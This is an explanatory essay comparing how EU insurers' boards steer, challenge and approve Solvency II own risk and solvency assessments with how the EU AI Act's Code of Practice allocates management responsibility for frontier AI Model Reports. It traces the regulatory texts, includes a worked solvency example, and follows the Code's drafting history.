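# Board approval of insurers' risk and solvency assessments compared with management responsibility for frontier AI risk reports

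## What are an ORSA and a frontier AI risk report, and why does a board's role in them matter?

Insurers in the European Union must regularly assess their risks and the capital they need to bear them, in an exercise called the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Supervisors expect an insurer's board of directors to steer the assessment, question it and approve the result. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models now write frontier AI risk reports, which have a similar purpose. In these reports, a developer describes the large-scale harm that a model could cause and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's code of practice calls for these developers to assign responsibility for such risk across their management, but it does not plainly require a board to approve the report. In both industries, specialists do the analysis before it reaches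 the directors.

### Insurers, solvency and the ORSA

An insurer collects premiums in exchange for a promise to pay later, such as when a house floods or a policyholder dies. It cannot know in advance how large the claims will be or what its investments will be worth when it has to pay them. It is solvent as long as its assets cover its obligations. The surplus makes up most of its own funds, which absorb losses in a bad year. Customers have no practical way to check those funds, though someone with a life policy may depend on them for forty years, so the law sets a minimum. In the EU that law is Solvency II, which covers insurers' capital, governance and supervision.

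The most important minimum here is the solvency capital requirement (SCR). Article 101 of the Solvency II Directive defines it as the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The article appears in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU agency that writes guidelines for insurers and their national supervisors. If L is the amount by which own funds might shrink over the coming year, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which the probability that L exceeds x is at most 0.005. An insurer with an SCR of €100 million should therefore lose more than €100 million in only one year out of 200. The SCR does not measure how much more it would lose in that year.

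Insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula or an internal model that the supervisor has approved. The calculation covers existing business and the new business they expect to write within 12 months. It includes underwriting, market, credit and operational risks, but only to the extent that an insurer can quantify them. The operational component excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation.

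An insurer can meet this requirement and still be heading for financial trouble, so Solvency II also requires an ORSA. Article 45 of the directive, which appears in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, divides the assessment into three parts. The insurer works out its overall solvency needs, given its own risks, its strategy and its limits on how much risk it will tolerate. It checks that it continuously meets the capital rules and the rules on technical provisions, the sums it sets aside for future claims. It also assesses how far its actual risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR.

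The ORSA of an insurer that covers houses along one river should include risks and plans that the standard formula can miss. The formula rests on assumptions suited to a typical insurer, so it may understate what a single flood would cost this one. It also measures risk over only one year, so it doesn't capture flooding that may worsen over twenty years or a plan to enter motor insurance in two years.

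*Solvency II* (Redmond and Shaughnessy, 2016), an introduction for Irish actuaries, describes the ORSA as being as much about the process as the report. An insurer carries out an ORSA at least once a year, and without delay after a significant change in its risks. It subjects its material risks to stress tests or scenarios, explains how it would deal with the risks it cannot quantify, and sends the results to its supervisor. In its final report on the ORSA guidelines, EIOPA stressed that nobody should treat this work as a compliance exercise. It has since proposed deleting some of its ORSA and governance guidelines, and the revised set is due to take effect on 30 January 2027 (Hadjistyllis, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, 2026).

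An ORSA does not set a capital requirement. If the river insurer concludes that it needs €130 million while its SCR is €100 million, its legal minimum stays at €100 million unless the supervisor raises it through a separate procedure. Insurers must take the ORSA into account in their strategic decisions, but it protects policyholders only if the people in charge act on it, for example by holding more capital or writing fewer policies near the river.

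### Risk reports for frontier AI models

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, and other companies build products on it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models carry systemic risk. This is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will lead to large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold is training that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission says these duties apply to only a small number of developers.

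The Act leaves much open about how developers should assess and limit the risk. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in ten commitments. Developers may sign up to this chapter, "the Code" for short, to show that they comply with the Act, or they may show this by other means. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

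The Framework, one of two main documents the Code requires, applies to the developer as a whole. It sets out tiers of model capability for each of these risks, the safeguards for each tier, the developer's criteria for judging a risk acceptable, and who is responsible for what. Solvency II sets the tolerable chance of ruinous loss at one year in 200. No such figure exists for AI, and each developer chooses its own limit. According to CSET, writing down limits in advance offers some protection because a company cannot then easily loosen them to suit a release. The protection is partial, since signatories may update their Frameworks if they record how and why.

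A Model Report usually covers one model and goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. It must contain a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead. It also includes test results, a description of the safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must submit the report by the time the model reaches the market. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but must still provide the justification by the original deadline. Developers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

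Some developers also publish risk reports under their own safety policies. "Frontier AI risk report" is the general term for both these and Model Reports.

An ORSA covers losses to the company, whereas a Model Report covers harm to everyone else. Insurers state their figures in euros with a probability, while Samwald and colleagues let a developer express its estimate of a systemic risk in a word such as "moderate" or "critical". A signatory of the Code may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, so this judgement directly decides whether a product can launch, but an ORSA does not block anything by itself. Yet the insurer's board has an explicit part in the assessment, and the Code is much vaguer about who must approve a Model Report.

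### Boards and management bodies

Company law arranges boards in two main ways. In a one-tier system, common in Ireland, Britain and the United States, a single board has executive directors, who also run the company, and non-executive directors, who don't manage the company but oversee those who do. In a two-tier system such as Germany's, a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board of non-executives oversees the managers.

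Solvency II covers all of these with one phrase, the "administrative, management or supervisory body", or AMSB. In a one-tier company, the AMSB is the single board, according to EIOPA's *Explanatory Text On the Proposal for Guidelines on the System of Governance* (2013). In a two-tier company, national law determines whether the AMSB is the management board, the supervisory board or both. If national law doesn't specify, it is the management board, under the legal definition in EIOPA's *Definitions*. In some companies, "board approval" of an ORSA can therefore mean approval by the executives whose staff produced it.

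The Code divides the "management body" into two functions. Members with the executive function set strategy and run the company, and members with the supervisory function oversee them. The supervisory function corresponds to the non-executive directors or the supervisory board. The executive function corresponds less closely to a board role, because Samwald and colleagues give as examples of its members a head of research, a chief risk officer and a vice president, who seldom sit on the board of an American company. For several tasks, the Code also allows "another suitable independent body" to take the place of the supervisory function. When the Code assigns a duty to the "management body" without naming the function, readers therefore learn little about the role of non-executive directors.

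### Owning, approving, challenging, overseeing, assuring

*The Three Lines Model*, revised in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, describes how companies usually divide risk work. Business units take and manage risks (the first line), while risk and compliance staff support, monitor and challenge the business units (the second line). Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether this works and reports to management and the board (the third line).

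Five verbs describe what these people and the board do, and everyday usage tends to run them together.

- To own a risk is to manage it and answer for the outcome. An assessment can have an owner too, namely whoever decides what it must cover and then uses it to run the company.
- To approve is to take a formal decision, as a named body, without which a report is not final or an action cannot go ahead.
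- Directors challenge an assessment when they question its scope, assumptions, evidence or conclusion and have the power to have it changed. If management can ignore the question, it does not count as challenge in this sense.
- Overseeing means keeping watch, over time, on the way others assess and limit risk, without doing that work or deciding each case.
- To assure is to check independently that risk management is adequate and to tell the board what the check found. Boards mostly receive assurance and seldom provide it.

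A comparison of the two industries should distinguish owning a risk from owning the assessment of it. The Code gives "systemic risk ownership" to executives, such as a head of product, whose business creates the risk. Irish insurance supervisors have asked for "board ownership" of the ORSA, meaning the assessment itself. A board can own that while executives own the risks it describes.

Redmond and Shaughnessy relay feedback from the Central Bank of Ireland, the national supervisor, that some Irish insurers' boards had acted merely as a "reviewer" of the ORSA. Such a board can read, question and approve the finished document without having chosen which scenarios the staff should test. The central bank wanted the process to start at the top and the board to consider it actively.

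A board at an AI company could oversee systemic risk without approving the company's risk reports. For example, a developer might ask a committee of non-executive directors to oversee systemic risk, as the Code suggests. The committee might hear every quarter about testing, staffing and incidents but never vote on a Model Report. Under the Code, a Model Report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the applicable governance procedures require, and the company's procedures might leave approval to the chief executive.

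### What a signature can add

What does a board's signature add when the board did not do the analysis? The IIA considers directors to be in a weak position because they meet only a few times a year, hold other jobs and delegate the work to management, which leaves the company's owners two steps away from what is going on. It says directors can gain some confidence by asking management but ultimately need independent validation. The IIA represents internal auditors, who are paid to provide such validation, so its remedy is predictable, but its description of the problem is harder to dispute.

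For insurers, EIOPA separated the findings from the decision about them. The risk and actuarial functions must be able to report their results and concerns directly to the AMSB, and nobody else may restrict what they report. The AMSB decides how to react and may decide to do nothing, but it may not suppress the findings or tone them down to match its decision. On this view, directors who sign an ORSA accept the assessment as a basis for running the company and become answerable for what they do with it, but they do not vouch for the calculations as an actuary would.

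Board review can be valuable because staff who expect hard questions may prepare more carefully, and a non-executive director with no product to launch can insist on a delay that a product manager would resist. But these benefits depend on whether the directors can tell a weak assumption from a sound one. If they can't, they will tend to sign what management gives them, and outsiders may take the signature as evidence of scrutiny that never happened. An insurance director without actuarial training can still ask why the stress test assumed a 20% fall in share prices rather than 40%. The equivalent question about a Model Report might be whether the testers drew out everything the model can do, and a director may find the answer much harder to judge.

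## What must an insurer's board do with the ORSA?

Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, which creates the ORSA, places every duty on "the undertaking", meaning the insurance company, and does not mention the board. Article 40 gives the board (the AMSB) ultimate responsibility for the company's compliance with all the rules adopted under the directive. Together the two articles make directors answerable if the company has no proper ORSA, but they don't tell directors to read it, question it or vote on it. Those instructions come from lower layers of law, where the less binding texts are more specific.

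### How binding each layer is

The directive binds insurers through the national laws that implement it. Its Article 41 requires insurers to have a written risk management policy, which the board (the AMSB) must approve in advance. Because risk management includes the ORSA, EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) concludes that an insurer also needs an ORSA policy, which sets out how the assessment will run. The board's approval of this policy therefore has a firmer legal basis than its approval of any single assessment.

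The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35 applies to insurers directly. Its ORSA articles cover the content of the assessment and of the report to the supervisor, while the board's role appears in a disclosure rule. Under the 2015 text, each insurer must state in its yearly public report on solvency how often its AMSB reviews and approves the ORSA. This wording implies board approval but does not require it. An insurer whose board never approved an ORSA could in theory comply by publishing that fact, though its supervisor would probably follow up.

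The idea that the AMSB should challenge the ORSA's results first appears in EIOPA's guidelines. Under Guideline 2, the AMSB should take "an active part" in the ORSA, which includes steering how the assessment is performed and "challenging the results". Guideline 2 does not mention approval. Under Guideline 6, insurers should tell staff the results once the AMSB has approved them, so here too approval is assumed.

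These guidelines work by "comply or explain", and the duty to explain falls mainly on supervisors. Within two months of publication, each national supervisor must tell EIOPA whether it complies or intends to, and give reasons if it does not. EIOPA publishes refusals and treats supervisors that don't reply as non-compliant. Insurers must also make every effort to follow the guidelines. In practice, a board's own supervisor expects it to follow Guideline 2 and has other powers to back up that expectation. For example, the directive lets a supervisor, in exceptional cases, raise the capital requirement of an insurer with serious governance failings.

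EIOPA's explanatory text, which ranks below the guidelines, sets out in more detail what supervisors expect. It is the only level of the rules that mentions a written record of the board's challenge, which is the last item on its list of what the ORSA file should hold.

Insurers objected to much of this detail when EIOPA consulted on it, because they could not find the requirements for documentation and stress tests in EU law. EIOPA conceded that not every ORSA requirement follows from Article 45 or the Delegated Regulation alone, but argued that some follow only from the governance rules read as a whole. For example, a company cannot prepare for bad outcomes unless it analyses some. This argument is reasonable for stress tests, but it also means that a board's duty to challenge depends on an interpretation of the directive that EIOPA can revise.

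### One ORSA cycle

The cycle starts with the policy, which the board approves. It describes the procedures and explains how the insurer's risks and approved risk limits relate to the capital it needs. It also sets the frequency of stress tests, the standards for data and the events that would trigger an ORSA outside the usual timetable. Directors who worry about a particular risk can use the policy to make sure it gets attention, months before they see any figures. Some regulators ask for more. Guidance from Gibraltar's regulator, outside the EU, calls for the policy to explain how the board "owns" the process and to require the board's approval every year, according to the regulatory news service RegAlert.

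The board next steers the choice of scenarios, where its steering probably has the most effect. Insurers choose their own methods, but EIOPA expects the scenarios to include highly unfavourable situations. It also expects reverse stress tests, which start from the failure of the business and work back to the events that could cause it. The river insurer's board might ask for a scenario with two floods in a single winter, after which reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) refuse to renew its cover. The AMSB also gives instructions on what management would do if certain risks came true, because an assessment can look comfortable only because it assumes such actions. If staff assume that the company would cancel its dividend after a flood, the directors are well placed to say whether they would. The file should describe the scenarios, list the assumptions and justify them.

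Staff then draft the ORSA with little involvement from the board. The draft gives an amount or range for the capital the insurer needs over one year and over a longer period, with plans for raising more if necessary. The file must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work, so a summary for directors would not be enough.

When the draft arrives, the board challenges it. EIOPA expects directors to question which risks the staff identified, how they assessed them, and whether the assumptions behind the SCR suit this company. Directors have to examine those assumptions one by one, because EIOPA considers it unlikely that comparing the ORSA and SCR totals could show whether the SCR fits the insurer's risks. For example, if the insurer's needs are €95 million in the ORSA and its SCR is €100 million, that does not necessarily mean the SCR is on the safe side. The two figures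 may use different time horizons and confidence levels, and the ORSA figure may include the effect of management actions that the SCR leaves out.

The record of the board's challenge to the ORSA has no prescribed form. A minute stating that the board "discussed and noted" the ORSA would technically be a record, but it would not show an outsider what anyone asked or whether the answer changed the assessment.

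The board then approves the process and the results. Based on these, it also approves the short-term and long-term capital plans, which should include alternatives in case conditions are worse than expected. The company sends the results and conclusions to the relevant staff only after these approvals, in an internal report detailed enough for them to act on. This prevents staff from using figures that the board may still change.

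The insurer must also report to the supervisor, and can use the internal report for this if it is detailed enough. EIOPA's preparatory *Guidelines on Forward Looking assessment of own risks* (2013), which used the same words about steering and challenging, set a deadline of two weeks after the AMSB had reviewed and approved the assessment. The Delegated Regulation keeps the two weeks but counts them from the conclusion of the assessment. The report must cover the results, the conclusions the company drew, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the company's capital needs with its legal requirements and own funds. It does not have to include the record of the AMSB's challenge, which stays in the company's files unless a supervisor asks for it.

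Finally, the insurer uses the results, at least to manage its capital, plan its business and design products. Before the insurer makes a major decision that could materially affect its risks or own funds, such as entering a new line of business, EIOPA also expects it to consider how the decision would change the last assessment. This doesn't require a full new ORSA, but the insurer must carry one out afterwards if the decision significantly changes its risks.

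### Who helps the directors

Solvency II requires every insurer to have a risk management function and an actuarial function, and both can help the board assess the draft. The risk management function reports on the company's exposures and advises the AMSB, including on strategic matters such as mergers. The actuarial function coordinates the calculation of technical provisions and tells the AMSB how reliable and adequate they are. For the ORSA, Guideline 11 gives the actuarial function the tasks of advising whether the company would continuously meet the rules on technical provisions and identifying the risks that arise from uncertainty in the calculation. The second task is useful to directors because provisions are estimates, and errors in them affect own funds. For example, a 3% error in a provision of €800 million for future claims amounts to €24 million of own funds, before tax.

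Ireland goes further. The Central Bank of Ireland's domestic actuarial rules require the head of the actuarial function to give the board an opinion on each ORSA. The opinion must cover at least the range of risks and the adequacy of the stress scenarios, the appropriateness of the financial projections, and continuous compliance with the rules on technical provisions. This means a named professional must state in writing whether the scenarios are adequate, which a director without actuarial training would find hard to judge. If the board approves the ORSA despite a critical opinion, that opinion is evidence that the board knew of the problem.

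The actuary who signs the opinion works for the company and may have supplied part of the assessment, so the opinion provides less independent assurance than an outside reviewer's could. The actuary also does not have to state whether the company holds enough capital, because that decision remains with the board.

### A question that changes the result

A hypothetical life insurer has own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its solvency ratio (own funds divided by the SCR) is 150%. The legal minimum is 100%, and the board has set its own minimum at 130%. The draft ORSA shows the company comfortably above both.

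The draft assumes that 4% of customers cancel their policies each year. One director asks why, since 6% cancelled last year. The board has the staff rerun the figures at 6%. Own funds fall by €18 million, because they include expected profits from existing policies, and more cancellations reduce those profits. The SCR rises by €10 million, because one of the standard formula's tests raises the assumed cancellation rate by half. That increase is now three percentage points instead of two, which causes a larger loss in this example.

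| € million | First draft | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 150 | 132 |
| SCR | 100 | 110 |
| Solvency ratio | 150% | 120% |
| Own funds needed for a ratio of 130% | 130 | 143 |
| Distance from the board's minimum | +20 | −11 |

The board first has to settle what the 120% means. Technical provisions must rest on best estimates, so if 6% is the more realistic cancellation rate, the actuaries must correct the provisions, and 120% is the company's actual ratio. If last year was unusual and 4% is still the best estimate, the official ratio stays at 150%, but it would fall to 120% if cancellations remained high. The board cannot choose the interpretation it prefers, because the actuarial function must be free to report its own view. But it can ask for several more years of data and an explanation of last year's figure.

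Suppose the evidence supports 6%. The company still meets its legal requirement with €22 million to spare. If own funds had fallen below the SCR, it would have had to inform the supervisor immediately and submit a recovery plan within two months. At 120% it has breached only its own limit, so the response is largely up to the directors. They could raise €11 million of new capital, or reduce the SCR to about €101.5 million (132 ÷ 1.3) by buying reinsurance or selling risky investments. They could also combine the two. With €5 million of new capital, the SCR would need to fall by only about €4.6 million.

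They could also lower their minimum to 120%, which is legal and costs nothing, but this would be hard to defend because a limit that moves whenever the company breaches it does not constrain anyone. They could better defend a temporary breach by setting a date for returning to 130% and listing the steps for getting there. Whichever option the board chooses, the file should contain the director's question, both sets of figures, the decision and the reasons for it.

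Suppose the managers had also planned a dividend of €15 million, which neither column of the table deducts. The dividend would have left a ratio of 135% on the first draft's figures, still above the board's minimum. On the corrected figures it would leave 106%, so a bad quarter could take the company below its legal requirement.

### When the insurer builds its own model

The directive is much more explicit about the board's role when an insurer uses an internal model instead of the standard formula. Under Article 116, the AMSB approves the application to the supervisor and any later application for a major change to the model, and is responsible for systems that keep the model working properly. Article 120 makes the AMSB responsible for ensuring that the model's design and operation stay appropriate and that the model continues to reflect the company's risks.

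The difference probably exists because an internal model itself sets the legal minimum. If a change to the model reduced the SCR in the example from €100 million to €90 million, the ratio would rise from 150% to about 167% without any new capital. Managers therefore have an interest in such changes. The board relies on the risk management function, which designs and tests the model and must tell the AMSB how the model performs, where it needs improvement and how work on known weaknesses is going. The Delegated Regulation requires the people who validate the model to be independent of those who develop and run it.

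An insurer that calculates its SCR with an internal model must show that it also uses the model to run the company, including in the ORSA. This "use test" creates a difficulty for directors, because the ORSA is also supposed to show whether the SCR suits the company's risks. If both figures come from the same model, the board has no independent second estimate. EIOPA accepts that an insurer need not rely on its model alone for the ORSA. The ORSA should also consider risks outside the model, how they interact with those inside it, and whether any of them requires a change to the model. An insurer may use simpler methods for this work, and they don't need the approval required for a model that calculates the SCR.

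### What changes on 30 January 2027

An amended version of Solvency II applies from 30 January 2027 and gives boards more ORSA work to direct. Insurers with a material exposure to climate change will have to examine at least two long-term scenarios in the ORSA, one with global warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above 2°C. Some insurers will also have to analyse how trouble in the wider economy could affect them and how their own behaviour could affect financial markets. Milliman's *EIOPA consultations and the Solvency II review* (2024) lists draft criteria for deciding which insurers must do this wider analysis. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) expects the Solvency II review to strengthen the ORSA's treatment of liquidity, forward-looking scenarios and cyber risk.

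A&L Goodbody's *Financial Services Regulation and Compliance* (2026) explains that the review creates a category of small and non-complex insurers with lighter governance requirements. These insurers may carry out the ORSA every two years, unless the supervisor wants it more often or their risks change significantly. Their boards could therefore challenge and approve a full ORSA half as often.

EIOPA's guidelines are changing separately, as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, 294 guidelines in total, including the sets on the ORSA and governance. It aimed to cut at least 25% where possible. Hadjistyllis, who summarised the plan for Europe's actuaries, counts about 83 deletions, or 28%. Neither EIOPA's announcement nor this summary lists the ORSA guidelines marked for deletion, so we can't tell from them whether Guideline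 2 is included.

EIOPA's two main reasons for deleting guidelines were that the revised law already covers the point and that the practice is well established. Insurers accepted the first reason more readily than the second. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, observed in its July reply, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), that deleting a guideline saves no work if the underlying legal duty remains. It warned that small insurers and newcomers may still need guidance that others find obvious. On the ORSA, it asked EIOPA to keep clear how the assessment feeds into strategic decisions, but did not defend any particular guideline.

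The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) argued that a practice may be well established because a guideline exists, and could erode without it as supervisors' staff change and memories fade. The association applied this argument to rules on own funds and objected to deleting several guidelines on internal models, including one that keeps attention on the one-year horizon. It did not comment on the ORSA guidelines. Its only point on governance was that one guideline still lets national law decide how long a director's past offences count, while the amended Article 40 sets ten years.

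Yet the association's argument applies especially to Guideline 2. In the 2015 texts, no higher-level rule tells a board to steer or challenge the ORSA, so EIOPA could hardly delete the guideline as a duplicate and would have to rely on established practice instead. If the guideline were deleted, directors would still have ultimate responsibility under Article 40 and would still approve the ORSA policy, but a supervisor who found a passive board could not point to any text telling it to challenge the assessment.

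EIOPA had not announced a decision by late summer. In August, the web page for its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) listed the April paper but no final report. In September, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) repeated its criticism in its magazine and still described the cuts as a proposal. Until revised guidelines apply, the 2015 wording of Guideline 2 remains in place.

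## What does the EU Code ask of an AI company's management body?

Under EIOPA's Guideline 2, an insurer's board should steer and challenge the insurer's risk and solvency assessment. In Commitment 8 of the Code, by contrast, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The commitment sets out these roles in detail but does not specify who approves a Model Report.

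### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1 of the Code names four responsibilities. Oversight covers the company's processes for assessing and limiting systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, running those processes and leading the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with the processes and checking on them. Assurance means telling the supervisory function, or another independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

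A signatory splits these responsibilities across five levels: the supervisory function or another suitable independent body, the executive function, operational teams, internal assurance providers such as internal audit, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. It needs to include the last two only if it has them. The split must suit the company's structure and complexity. Because that requirement alone would permit almost any split, Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that they presume to be sufficient, with lighter terms for small and medium-sized companies.

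| Responsibility | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the supervisory function, if the company prefers |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the research, product or other core business that creates the risk; they delegate parts to operational managers | The same |
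| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run any of that business | At least one executive |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory function, which periodically assesses the processes itself |

A company may organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption and must justify its arrangement to the AI Office. Even the standard arrangement must be appropriate for the risks of the company's models, so the office could still object if a company with very dangerous models adopted a minimal version.

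The executive in charge of monitoring must also conduct the risk assessments, which explains why this person must not run research or product development. Otherwise, a head of product with a launch date to meet would be judging the evidence for the launch. The same logic presumably excludes the chief executive, who is responsible for the whole business. But the protection is limited, because the head of product and the chief risk officer may both report to the chief executive, and Measure 8.1 has no rule on who hires, pays or dismisses the person who monitors.

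The option of "another suitable independent body" is harder to assess. The Code gives a council or board as examples. Its glossary defines "independent external" people as free of financial, operational and management ties to the company, but does not define "independent" alone. A developer might therefore give oversight to a council of outside scientists. They could well understand the evidence better than an audit committee, but they might have no power to delay a launch or replace the chief executive.

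Commitments 7 and 8 mention approval by the supervisory function only once, in an example for smaller companies. Their directors might carry out the periodic assessment by approving the company's Framework assessment. This assessment, which is separate from a Model Report, is a check at least every 12 months on whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The example makes sense as a substitute for assurance, in which a start-up without internal auditors has its directors do the checking. It is weak evidence that the directors of a large developer must approve anything.

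The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. The report interprets the Measure from its wording, context and purpose, and adds a checklist for developers. It also considers *effet utile*, the EU law principle of favouring the reading that gives a rule practical effect. One could argue on that basis that a committee can't oversee risk processes without ever seeing a Model Report, though the wording of Measure 8.1 doesn't go that far.

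### Resources and room to disagree

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee whether everyone with a responsibility gets appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a large model takes the same scarce chips as training the next one or serving customers, and a risk team with too few chips may not discover everything the model can do. A director without technical training can ask how much computing time the team requested and how much it received. However, the Measure does not specify which function of the management body must provide this oversight, so the executives could handle it among themselves.

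Measure 8.3 deals with risk culture. People with responsibilities for systemic risk should take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it, and the Measure lists signs that a company has the right culture. These signs include leaders explaining the Framework to staff, anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the staff who assess risk to do so without bias.

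The Code's closest equivalent to an insurance board's duty to challenge is an item in the same list, "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". This is much weaker than Guideline 2, because it is one example of an indicator and it concerns whether the company permits challenge, without requiring anyone in particular to do it. A company where any engineer may object to a launch would show this sign of a healthy culture even if its directors never asked a question.

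### A Model Report on its way to the AI Office

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. It must confirm its Framework by 18 May, two weeks before the launch. The board is involved at this stage only if the company's own procedures require its approval.

Staff identify and analyse the model's risks under the executive who monitors those risks. The Code does not require directors to choose scenarios or set the scope of tests, whereas an insurer's board should do so when it steers the ORSA.

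The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a capability. Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

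Launching a model involves a judgement that the risk is acceptable and a decision to proceed. The Code assigns both to "Signatories", meaning the company. The Framework has to describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing systemic risk, and the glossary counts the judgement on acceptability as part of that assessment. A reader could therefore expect the Framework to show who is responsible for the judgement. The Code has no similar rule for the decision to proceed, so the chief executive, a group of executives or the full board could take it. The same person could both judge the risk acceptable and order the launch.

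Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside actors had a say and how independent evaluators' findings influenced the decision. A reasonable description would also name whoever decided, although the Measure does not list this. If the chief executive decided alone, the company would have to tell the AI Office so or leave a noticeable gap in the report. The office can therefore learn what role the board played, although the Measure does not require the board to have one.

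The AI Office should receive the report on 1 June. Even if the Office accepts a delay, the interim version due that day must already contain the account of the decision. Commitment 7 mentions confirmation only for updates, which the company must share within five business days of confirming them, so it doesn't expressly require even the company's own approvals for the first report.

Measure 8.1 doesn't tie oversight to a launch either, so a risk committee could first read the report at its September meeting and still meet its oversight responsibility.

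The AI Office may also want to know about choices made before the decision to proceed. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories of the Code, because Measure 10.1 requires them to track the key decisions in their risk assessment and show these to the AI Office on request. But the company judges which decisions are key, and the office has to know enough to ask. The criticism therefore still applies to many of the choices a director would most need to question, such as ending a test after two weeks when a third week might have changed the result.

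### What the drafters added and dropped

Earlier versions of the text gave boards a more visible role. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under that draft, developers would have assigned responsibility for systemic risk to executives and to the board, which could, for example, set up a risk committee. The board would also have received a yearly assessment of the company's safety framework. Another rule, which is not in the final Code, would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they had used for their own decision.

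The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has more extensive provisions on management bodies than any other version of the Code. A developer's Framework would have explained how the company escalates decisions about development and release, including to its management body. Performance indicators for larger companies included a chief risk officer and a committee of directors to which internal auditors report directly. Directors with a supervisory role would have had access to at least everything the company documents for the AI Office, and would have received regular assessments of whether the Framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. This draft introduced the term "management body", which the drafters took from the EU's Digital Services Act so that the text would fit companies without a separate board and executive team.

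Some respondents found the governance commitment too prescriptive. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, replied that this was partly because people had misread the indicators as compulsory. They removed the indicators throughout the Code and replaced those on governance with the four responsibilities and the presumption. Because respondents had also asked which existing standards would count, the draft lets a company satisfy the measure on responsibilities just by following one of several, such as the IIA's Three Lines Model. It also adds the option of an independent body, to suit companies of different types and sizes.

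The third draft merged the commitment on development and release decisions into the one on risk acceptance, a change it described as streamlining. The merged commitment no longer mentioned escalating decisions to the management body. The draft also dropped the separate check on whether companies had followed their Frameworks, after developers complained about paperwork. A link to the directors remained, since the supervisory function or another independent body would receive each assessment of the Framework's adequacy within five business days.

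The commitments in the final Code of July 2025 omit that five-day rule and the shortcut through existing standards. The third draft's standard arrangement required internal audit to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow industry best practice, but the final version requires only that internal assurance be "appropriate". The standard arrangement also now allows an independent body to provide oversight, where the third draft named only a committee of directors. A promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities was previously a separate commitment and is now one of the signs of a healthy culture in Measure 8.3, although EU whistleblower law still applies separately.

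Some changes made the text stronger. The final Code restored the check on whether a company has followed its Framework, and explicitly gave the monitoring executive the job of conducting risk assessments. The Model Report must now describe how the company decided to proceed, whereas the third draft asked only whether and how outside assessors had informed the decision. However, the third draft also had companies set out their decision-making procedures for not proceeding with a model in the Framework, and the final Code has no explicit equivalent. The AI Office could compare a procedure written in advance with what the company did, whereas a description written afterwards can be made to fit whatever happened.

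The drafters explained their changes to the second and third drafts in some detail, but not their changes to the final governance text. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints without connecting them to Commitment 8. The late cuts may have been a response to the earlier complaints about prescriptiveness and paperwork, but this is a guess.

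### Legal force, signatories and everyone else

The Code is voluntary, and the binding duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the Code remains subject to monitoring and possible adaptation. The main practical benefits of signing are less paperwork and more legal certainty, but even full adherence does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

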